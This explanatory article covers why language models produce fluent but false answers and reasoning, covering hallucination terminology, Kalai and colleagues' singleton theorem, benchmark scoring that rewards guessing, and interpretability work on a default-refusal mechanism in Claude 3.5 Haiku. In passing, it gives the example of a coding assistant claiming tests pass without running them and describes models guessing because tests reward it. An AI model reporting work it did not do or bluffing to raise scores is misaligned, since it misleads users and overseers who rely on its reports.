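# Fabricated but fluent reasoning in language models

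## How a language model produces text, and what counts as fabricated reasoning

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models, and people use them to write software, search documents and draft legal or medical advice. Much of what the models write is correct, but some of it is wrong and reads just as well. The errors can be in the reasoning as well as the facts. Fabricated reasoning is text in the form of an argument, calculation or report whose steps are false or did not produce the conclusion. A reader who checks only the conclusion can miss it, because the conclusion is sometimes right.

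### From a text to the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves the harbour at". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, adjusts each list based on the tokens before it, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. For illustration, "noon" might get 20%, "dawn" 15% and "six" 12%, with the rest spread over thousands of others. A simple routine then draws one token, say "noon", and adds it to the text. The calculation then runs again on "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon".

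The model need not draw the most probable token. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that a little randomness makes the output vary more like human writing. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that higher temperatures increase both the diversity of the output and the risk of error.

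The model does not look up a timetable at any point in this loop. If the training text gave this ferry's departure time often enough, the right hour will likely have a high probability. If it did not, the probabilities still add up to one, and the model still draws something that looks like a time of day.

Training sets the model's probabilities by penalizing it on real text. The penalty for each stretch of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For a single next token, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50% and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to reduce the average penalty. The penalty depends on what the text contained, whether or not it was true. The result is a base model, which only continues text. After a question, it may well produce four more questions, as in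 an exam paper.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then on rewards, which often come from people's judgements of its output. This changes the model's probabilities but not the loop that produces the text. Whether it makes a model more truthful depends on the measure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) cite work in which such training reduced errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used tests that included 2,400 purpose-built scenarios and found that training on human feedback significantly increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and similar forms of indifference to truth. Both findings could easily be true, since a human rater may mark down a well-known myth but still prefer an answer that claims more than the evidence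 supports.

Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. This requires no new mechanism, because every token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. Later steps can therefore use earlier partial results, such as "7 and 5 make 12, write 2, carry 1" when adding 347 and 285. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) emphasizes that reasoning models, unlike a parrot, gain information from their own output.

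Models can carry mistakes forward in the same way. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) describe models that elaborate on a flawed early step instead of correcting it. Some evidence also suggests that a chain of thought changes how models fail as well as how often. *The Character of Confabulation* tested a very small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on trivia questions with its reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the time and accuracy was 3%. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, accuracy rose to 17%, and it made up answers to 66%. The experiment covered 200 outputs from one model far weaker than those in commercial use, so the size of the effect may not carry over. De Boer and colleagues, by contrast, list chain-of-thought prompting among the techniques that reduce such errors.

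The last addition is the system prompt. A company that builds a product on a model writes instructions in ordinary language, for example "You answer questions for an airline. Do not promise refunds", and its software places them before the user's message. The model receives these instructions as tokens, just as it receives the user's message and any documents it reads. They shift the probabilities of what follows, often strongly, because developers use post-training to reward output that complies.

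### A fact, an argument, an account of the work

The simplest kind of fabrication is a made-up fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

A model can also fabricate an argument. It might present a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, but check only the first ten cases and assert that the pattern continues. The claim is false, because n = 40 gives 41 × 41.

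A model can also fabricate an account of its own work or thinking, as when a coding assistant writes "I ran the tests and they all pass" without having run any.

The distinction matters mostly because each kind of fabrication needs a different check. A reader can check the dissertation title in a library catalogue. An argument has to be followed line by line, since a true conclusion can come after an invalid step. Checking a claim about work requires a log of what the software did, because the quality of the prose doesn't show whether the work was done. Claims about thinking are the hardest to check. Researchers call the degree to which a written explanation reflects what actually produced the answer its faithfulness, and testing it takes experiments on the model itself.

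### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit

Researchers do not agree on a name for these errors, and the rival names carry rival diagnoses.

"Hallucination" is the usual term and the least precise. In early language research it meant output unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing a claim that was not in the original article. Later authors extended it to false statements about the world, then to faulty logic and ignored instructions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

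The word "hallucination" literally implies a fault of perception. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. De Boer and colleagues would keep the term for speech-recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns sound into text and sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke. Even then, they mean only that the error is functionally similar to a hallucination, not that the software experiences anything.

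Smith and colleagues prefer the term "confabulation". In clinical psychology, it means producing false memories that fill a gap, with no intent to deceive and no awareness that they are false. It occurs in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. The word implies that something plausible has filled a gap in knowledge, which fits the ferry example well but other errors less well. De Boer and colleagues also favour the term, but they place the likeness in observable behaviour and regard the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different, since a language model has no memory of past episodes to lose.

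"Confabulation" has also acquired two nearly opposite technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes the answer. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the term for an error that persists under every rewording and setting they try. If any equivalent wording recovers the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", which by their test would include the sotorasib error. That name comes from a well-known trick question in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

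Their distinction is useful in practice because the remedies they re-evaluated worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. But the label depends on how many rewordings the tester tries. Another rewording can change it from confabulation to semantic illusion, never the reverse.

"Bullshit" is the most provocative of the names and the only one that also applies to correct answers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used it for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about a paper of the same title, quotes a passage in which he notes that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to.

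In that paper, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) apply the idea to ChatGPT. They argue that developers design the system to produce convincing text, and that truth plays a part only to the extent that true sentences tend to be likely ones. They conclude that the output is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention. They argue more tentatively that it is also "hard" bullshit, because the system's function is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) likewise argues that the same process produces true and false outputs, and that only a human judge sorts them afterwards.

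A language model produces accurate and inaccurate statements by the same process, so an error does not require a separate malfunction. It does not follow that models are indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity carries signals that predict whether a statement is accurate. The output may not follow those signals, but a system with no relation to truth would not have them. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the case for indifference has implausible implications and incoherent aims, and that its rhetoric has been counterproductive in education.

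Pantsar and Fabry reject all three names. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the two things it compares are not similar enough, because no workable mapping connects them, or because its source is unclear. They ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes.

A survey cited by Kim and colleagues found that about 40% of researchers prefer "fabrication". The word can suggest intent, since a fabricator usually means to deceive, and *Confabulation* (2024) counts avoiding that suggestion as an advantage of its title term. But if "fabrication" just means something made up, it implies no theory of perception, memory or motive. It also covers arguments and work reports, which the other names fit awkwardly.

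### Two readings of "pattern completion"

A common explanation for all of these errors is that a language model only completes patterns, continuing a text in whatever way the patterns it learned in training make likely. People mean two different things by this claim.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), and many people have since applied it to much newer systems. On the strong reading of the phrase, a model has only the surface statistics of text, meaning which tokens tend to follow which and which tend to occur together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues try to refute this reading in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). They treat it as a claim that the phrase is often taken to imply, which is fairer than attributing every later use to the original paper.

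In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) treats a model as a fixed rule that takes a limited stretch of preceding text and returns probabilities for the next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in that rule, with no explicit logical mechanism behind it and no guarantee of consistency. This would explain both the successes and the failures of models. If it is right, we should expect good arguments wherever their form is regular enough to learn, but we have no reason to expect the prose to become less fluent when the logic is wrong.

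On the weak reading, the regularities that a model learns can include general procedures, some of which reason correctly. Text contains many sums but doesn't cover every pair of numbers, so a model that has learned to add will predict the answer to an unfamiliar sum better than one that has stored examples. Training a model to predict text can therefore favour learning the procedure. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that being trained on strings doesn't imply being able to represent only strings. It draws a comparison with children, who learn language from sounds without anyone concluding that they can represent only sounds.

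Zimmerman and colleagues tested this by describing rules for fictional languages that went against familiar patterns of text, without giving the models example outputs. They ran five model configurations, one of them a base model, 50 times on each rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and on translation tasks some outputs matched the answer key exactly. The researchers present these initial results, published as a preprint, as an existence proof of abstraction, not of human-like understanding. They also report that surface plausibility still strongly constrained the output.

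Neither argument refutes the other. Højer's description does not by itself rule out real procedures, since a pocket calculator also maps a limited input to an output by a fixed rule, and it adds correctly. But showing that models can follow an unfamiliar rule does not establish whether a model used any such procedure to produce a particular answer. The weak reading also has a problem, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge. If patterns can have any degree of abstraction, almost everything counts as pattern matching. Calling an answer pattern matching then no longer explains why it is right when another is wrong.

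Kalai and colleagues attribute errors mainly to fitting a model to the distribution of language when some of the facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. They warn against blaming word-by-word generation, even though a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" must then produce some date, whether or not it has the right one. People also speak one word after another, they point out, and from a purely statistical point of view, describing a model as autocomplete tells us no more than that. The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first word, times that of the second word given the first, and so on to the end, so any system that assigns probabilities to whole texts also implies a next-word predictor. They set aside questions of computation here and allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

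## Why models guess a birthday they do not know

On 11 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

When asked about his dissertation, the models invented more elaborate answers. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gave a title about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave one about learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). None of the models searched the web. They lacked the real title and made one up instead. All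 three invented titles would suit a researcher in his field, and ChatGPT named the right university, so the models had plenty of general knowledge to draw on.

Kalai and colleagues give two explanations for this guessing. First, they prove that a base model that fits its training text well would make up some facts even if every sentence in that text were true. Second, after pretraining, developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. The theorem is better supported than the second explanation, but it covers fewer systems.

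### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The theorem rests on the idea that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with a task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels statements as valid or as errors. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are plausible errors, picked at random with equal chances. A classifier can learn to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" because spelling follows rules, but it has no way to recognize a wrong birthday for someone it has never read about.

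A language model can do this sorting without any extra training, since it already gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues use a simple cut-off. If the model's probability for a statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement goes in the valid pile, and otherwise in the error pile. They then prove that, for any base model,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

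The symbols mean the following.

- err is the probability that the model, when it writes a statement, writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that land in the wrong pile when the model does the sorting.
- |V| is the number of plausible valid statements, and |E| the number of plausible errors.
- δ (delta) compares the model's own output with the training text. It is the difference between the share of the output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

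The proof treats the statements on each side of the cut-off separately. Above the cut-off, the sorting mistakes are erroneous statements that the model rates too highly. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the sorting test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the cut-off, the sorting mistakes are valid statements that the model rates too low. The training text contains no errors and supplies half the test, so the share of it that lies below the cut-off is twice the weight of these mistakes. The share of the model's own output below the cut-off is the same to within δ. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. Adding the results for the two sides of the cut-off gives the bound.

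If a model has never seen a person's birthday and the only possible statements are the 365 dates, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. That is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Dates above the cut-off account for none of the output or the training text, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is higher by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

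A model that always writes "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, since the theorem counts that answer as valid. The bound still holds because all of the model's output lies above the cut-off and none of the training text does, which makes δ equal to 1. A model that only repeats error-free training documents also makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that the existence of error-free models made the theorem hard to prove. The theorem rules out a model that has a small δ and also avoids errors on facts it could not have learned.

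### Why ordinary training keeps δ small

δ is a weak measure of calibration. Kalai and colleagues compare it to checking a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast chance of rain should match how often it rains, even if the forecaster can't tell one day from another. In the same way, a model can have a δ of zero and know nothing, as when it spreads its probability evenly over all possible birthdays.

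Training pushes δ down because a mismatch raises the penalty and is easy to fix without learning any new facts. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real text. Suppose 60% of the model's output lies above the cut-off but only 50% of the training text does. Multiplying every probability above the cut-off by two thirds, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one, turns the 60% into 50% and lowers the average penalty by about 0.02.

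Kalai and colleagues show that δ always equals how steeply the penalty changes with this scaling factor. The penalty is flat at a minimum, so δ is zero there. Applying this to a trained model assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum, both of which seem reasonable for large models. The paper also reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model is well calibrated and becomes less so after reinforcement learning.

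δ compares the model's probabilities with the training text, which is slightly different from measuring calibration in the everyday sense. In that sense, an assistant is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know could do very well on the everyday measure and badly on δ, since people who write about a birthday usually know it and so rarely write that they don't.

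### Facts that appear once

The bound only matters if err_iiv is large. To examine which facts make it large, Kalai and colleagues define an idealized class of "arbitrary facts", in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. Birthdays come close to this, because knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help you work out Adam Kalai's.

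Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the notebook. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is 20%. The same method can estimate how often someone will ask a language model about an arbitrary fact that was missing from its training text. The corresponding figure is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a private person's might appear only once, in an obituary.

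The number of singletons indicates how many similar facts the training text left out. The model is not bound to get the singletons themselves wrong, because it has seen each of them once and may remember them.

In the September 2025 paper the result is Theorem 2. With a probability of at least 99%, whatever the training method,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and ln is the natural logarithm. For birthdays in a fixed format, |E| is 364. Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and there are 100 million training examples. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. Since ln N is about 18.4, the third is 145.5/10,000, or about 1.5 points. The model's error rate on such questions is therefore at least 18% minus δ.

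With one million examples, the third term grows to 117.9/1,000, or 11.8 points, and the bound drops to about 8% minus δ. With 100,000 examples, the bound is below zero, so it rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result more simply, saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a fair approximation for a very large training set and a small δ, but the exact theorem is weaker. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model achieves an error rate of at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N, which is 20.1% in the 100-million case. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting is therefore between about 18% and 20%.

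Adding more statements of ignorance to the training text does not remove the bound, because the theorem already allows for any number of them. An "I don't know" in the training text reflects what its writer knew. A base model can learn how often people give that reply to a given question, but the frequency does not indicate what the model itself doesn't know.

Kalai and Vempala first proved a version of the link between singletons and hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for models that write statements unprompted and never abstain. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that truth in their framework depends only on the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 theorem instead works for any definition of an error, as long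 as the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise the error rate.

Singletons explain invented birthdays better than invented dissertation titles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that researchers publicize their work. A title tends to recur in CVs, announcements and reference lists, so few titles should be singletons, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The theorem allows this because it sets only a minimum error rate. Something else must cause the extra errors, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

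Models also miscount letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. R1, which spells the word out in its chain of thought, reliably gets the right answer, 1. No fact was missing, but V3 reads the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count.

### Why post-training does not remove the guessing

The theorem covers base models, but the DeepSeek-V3 that gave three wrong birthdays had been turned into an assistant by post-training, which could also have taught it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field scores its tests for the guessing that persists after post-training.

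Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability q of being right scores q points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences, whereas developers judge models mostly by exam-style tests.

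Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its guidelines give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a "fair" one with factual errors or hallucinations, so admitting ignorance can score below making something up. Several of the ten also use language models as graders, which occasionally accept a wrong answer.

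The 2026 paper illustrates the effect of this scoring with results from two of OpenAI's own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but most people looking for facts would surely prefer GPT-5-mini because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

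Such scoring rewards guessing as a matter of arithmetic, but it is harder to establish that this is the main reason models still guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Their argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not train two models under different scoring rules and compare them. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowers its accuracy on this test, which is weak evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Other pressures could produce the same behaviour, including human raters who prefer a specific answer to an admission of ignorance.

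### Charging for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

This formula puts the break-even point at t. An answer with probability q of being right scores q − (1−q) · t/(1−t) on average. Multiplying by 1−t gives q − t, so answering gains points on average when q is above t and loses them when q is below t. The penalty is 1 when t = 0.5 and 9 when t = 0.9.

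For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The September 2025 text prints 2, but the *Nature* version has the correct figure. Copying the error would change when a model should answer. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. With a penalty of 2, the model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 on average, so it should answer, contrary to the instruction.

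Some national exams have penalized wrong answers for years, but stating the penalty in a model's instructions is new. If the instructions include the penalty, the model can adjust its caution to each test. Otherwise, developers have to pick one level of caution for every test. To adjust, the model needs some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong, which models seem to have to some extent. When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers counted and that it should make its best guess, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions.

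The *Nature* paper also tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a fix for hallucination. The fix is a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues ran this check on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Same, with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the check |
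|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The table shows that the same check can look harmful or helpful depending on the scoring. It lowers every model's score on plain accuracy but raises it when the scoring includes a stated penalty. The comparison used default settings and did not equalize costs, so it is a poor guide to which model is best.

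The results were more worrying at the higher penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero even though the question stated the penalty, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake therefore makes it more cautious, but not nearly cautious enough.

The authors acknowledge that stated penalties have a drawback, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model could learn to admit uncertainty when a question states a confidence threshold and still guess when a user simply asks for a birthday.

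### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues reject the argument of Xu and colleagues (2024) that hallucination is inevitable, although the singleton theorem may seem to support it. They describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows this because the system has a large δ.

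The counterexample works because it treats "I don't know" as an acceptable reply to any question. Kalai and colleagues accept that a system that must give a substantive answer to every question will get some wrong. They cite Xu and colleagues as evidence that AI systems err on computationally hard problems, and give their own example of a request to decrypt a message that no feasible computation could decrypt. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues also say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody could find the answers to some real-world questions. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether abstaining counts as success.

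A database with a calculator avoids hallucination by covering almost nothing, and it would not make a useful assistant. A more serious obstacle is that avoiding invalid output conflicts with covering the full range of valid output. Kalai and colleagues describe theoretical work on this conflict by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025). This work shows that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

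When the scoring was not stated, the consistency check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. Whether that trade is worth it depends on the use. A doctor checking a dose would presumably accept it, but someone brainstorming quiz questions might not. Wrong answers are not inevitable for systems that are free to abstain, but nobody has shown that a general-purpose assistant can eliminate them without refusing a great many questions it would have answered correctly.

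### How often current models guess

Some newer tests penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult factual questions on economically relevant subjects. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues on how evaluations reward guessing. The benchmark gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for an abstention (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same scale and calls the result a net score.

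By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led this index with 54, according to Artificial Analysis, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Before Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared, the top score was GPT-6 Astra's 44.

The ranking by accuracy alone is different, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 68% of questions answered correctly. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so its score of 46 means it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly and abstained on about 10%. When Fable 5.1 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining roughly two times in three.

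Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the top three for accuracy, where third place is 66%. To score 54, it must therefore have answered at most about 12% of the questions wrong and declined to answer at least about 22%. It seems to lead because it declines questions it would be likely to get wrong, since its accuracy is no better than Fable 5.1's and probably a little worse. All these figures come from questions chosen to be hard, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models are wrong in everyday use.

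Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the list at 1%, meaning it abstained on 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model that abstained on every question would score 0%, so the rate is only informative alongside accuracy.

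*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, starts from the problem that accuracy hides how a model fails. A model that refuses two thirds of questions and a model that makes up answers to two thirds can have the same accuracy. To tell them apart, the paper uses a distinction from Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulation is confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked confabulation is a brief wrong answer to a direct question.

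The paper measures this in three ways: how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, how much it elaborates, and how far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. An automatic classification based on these measurements agreed fairly well with the researchers' hand labels on 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With reasoning switched on, the small model in the experiment produced spontaneous confabulations in 29% of its outputs and provoked ones in 37%.

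Switching reasoning on raised accuracy from 3% to 17%, so the experiment does not compare two conditions with equal accuracy, but it still supports penalizing mistakes. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, the model with reasoning on scores at best 17 − 66 = −49 points per hundred questions. With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time and so answered at most 28% of the questions wrongly, which gives a score of 3 − 28 = −25 at worst.

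## Why a model credited a researcher with a paper he did not write

Tests such as AA-Omniscience count how often a model answers when it should have abstained, but they don't show what inside the model led it to answer. Researchers have traced part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a very well-known paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

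According to Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model gave the two answers because a mechanism makes it decline by default, and a familiar name can switch that mechanism off. The researchers work at Anthropic, which released the model in October 2024.

### Features and attribution graphs

Much of the calculation in a language model takes place in neurons, simple units that each output a number. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute that approximately reproduces what Haiku's neurons do. It has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name. To label a feature, the researchers read passages that activate it. If the passages are all about Texas,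 they call it a Texas feature.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features led to one output token. The points are features, and each line shows how strongly one feature raised or lowered another. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove whatever contributes little and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph runs from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to make "Austin" likely.

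The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers raise or lower the activity of a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### A default refusal and what switches it off

The study's first example uses a name unfamiliar to Haiku, Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with nothing to mark it as a conversation, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". A sport usually follows these words, and pretraining rewards plausible guesses.

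In the usual chat format, the same model apologized and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The attribution graph shows two competing pathways. In one, features related to sport make the name of a sport more likely. In the other, which is stronger, a group of "can't answer" features makes an apology more likely. These features are active in text where an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. They receive input directly from features that are active in assistant conversations generally, so declining seems to be the default. A group of "unknown name" features further activates them, and this group also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

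For Haiku to answer a question, something must switch the default off. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

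The question about Batson's papers produced much the same pattern as the one about Batkin. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active, and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Haiku invented an answer, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

Several of the features that had suppressed the refusal for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, although more weakly. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Their explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model lacked information about his papers. Once the refusal was off, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

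This explanation fits the interventions, but it assumes that Haiku had no correct title to give. The model may have stored one and given a more famous title instead. In either case, it seems to have known something about Karpathy, since it picked a paper from the right field. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, obscures this by describing such errors as cases where the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, whereas Haiku apparently lacked the particular fact in the question.

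Lindsey and colleagues report several results that should lower confidence in the account. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, although the graph suggests it should have been. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes. The Karpathy error is a single example from one model, so it shows that a hallucination can arise in this way but not how often.

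### The same distinction in Gemma

Evidence from other models supports the idea of a known-or-unknown switch. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

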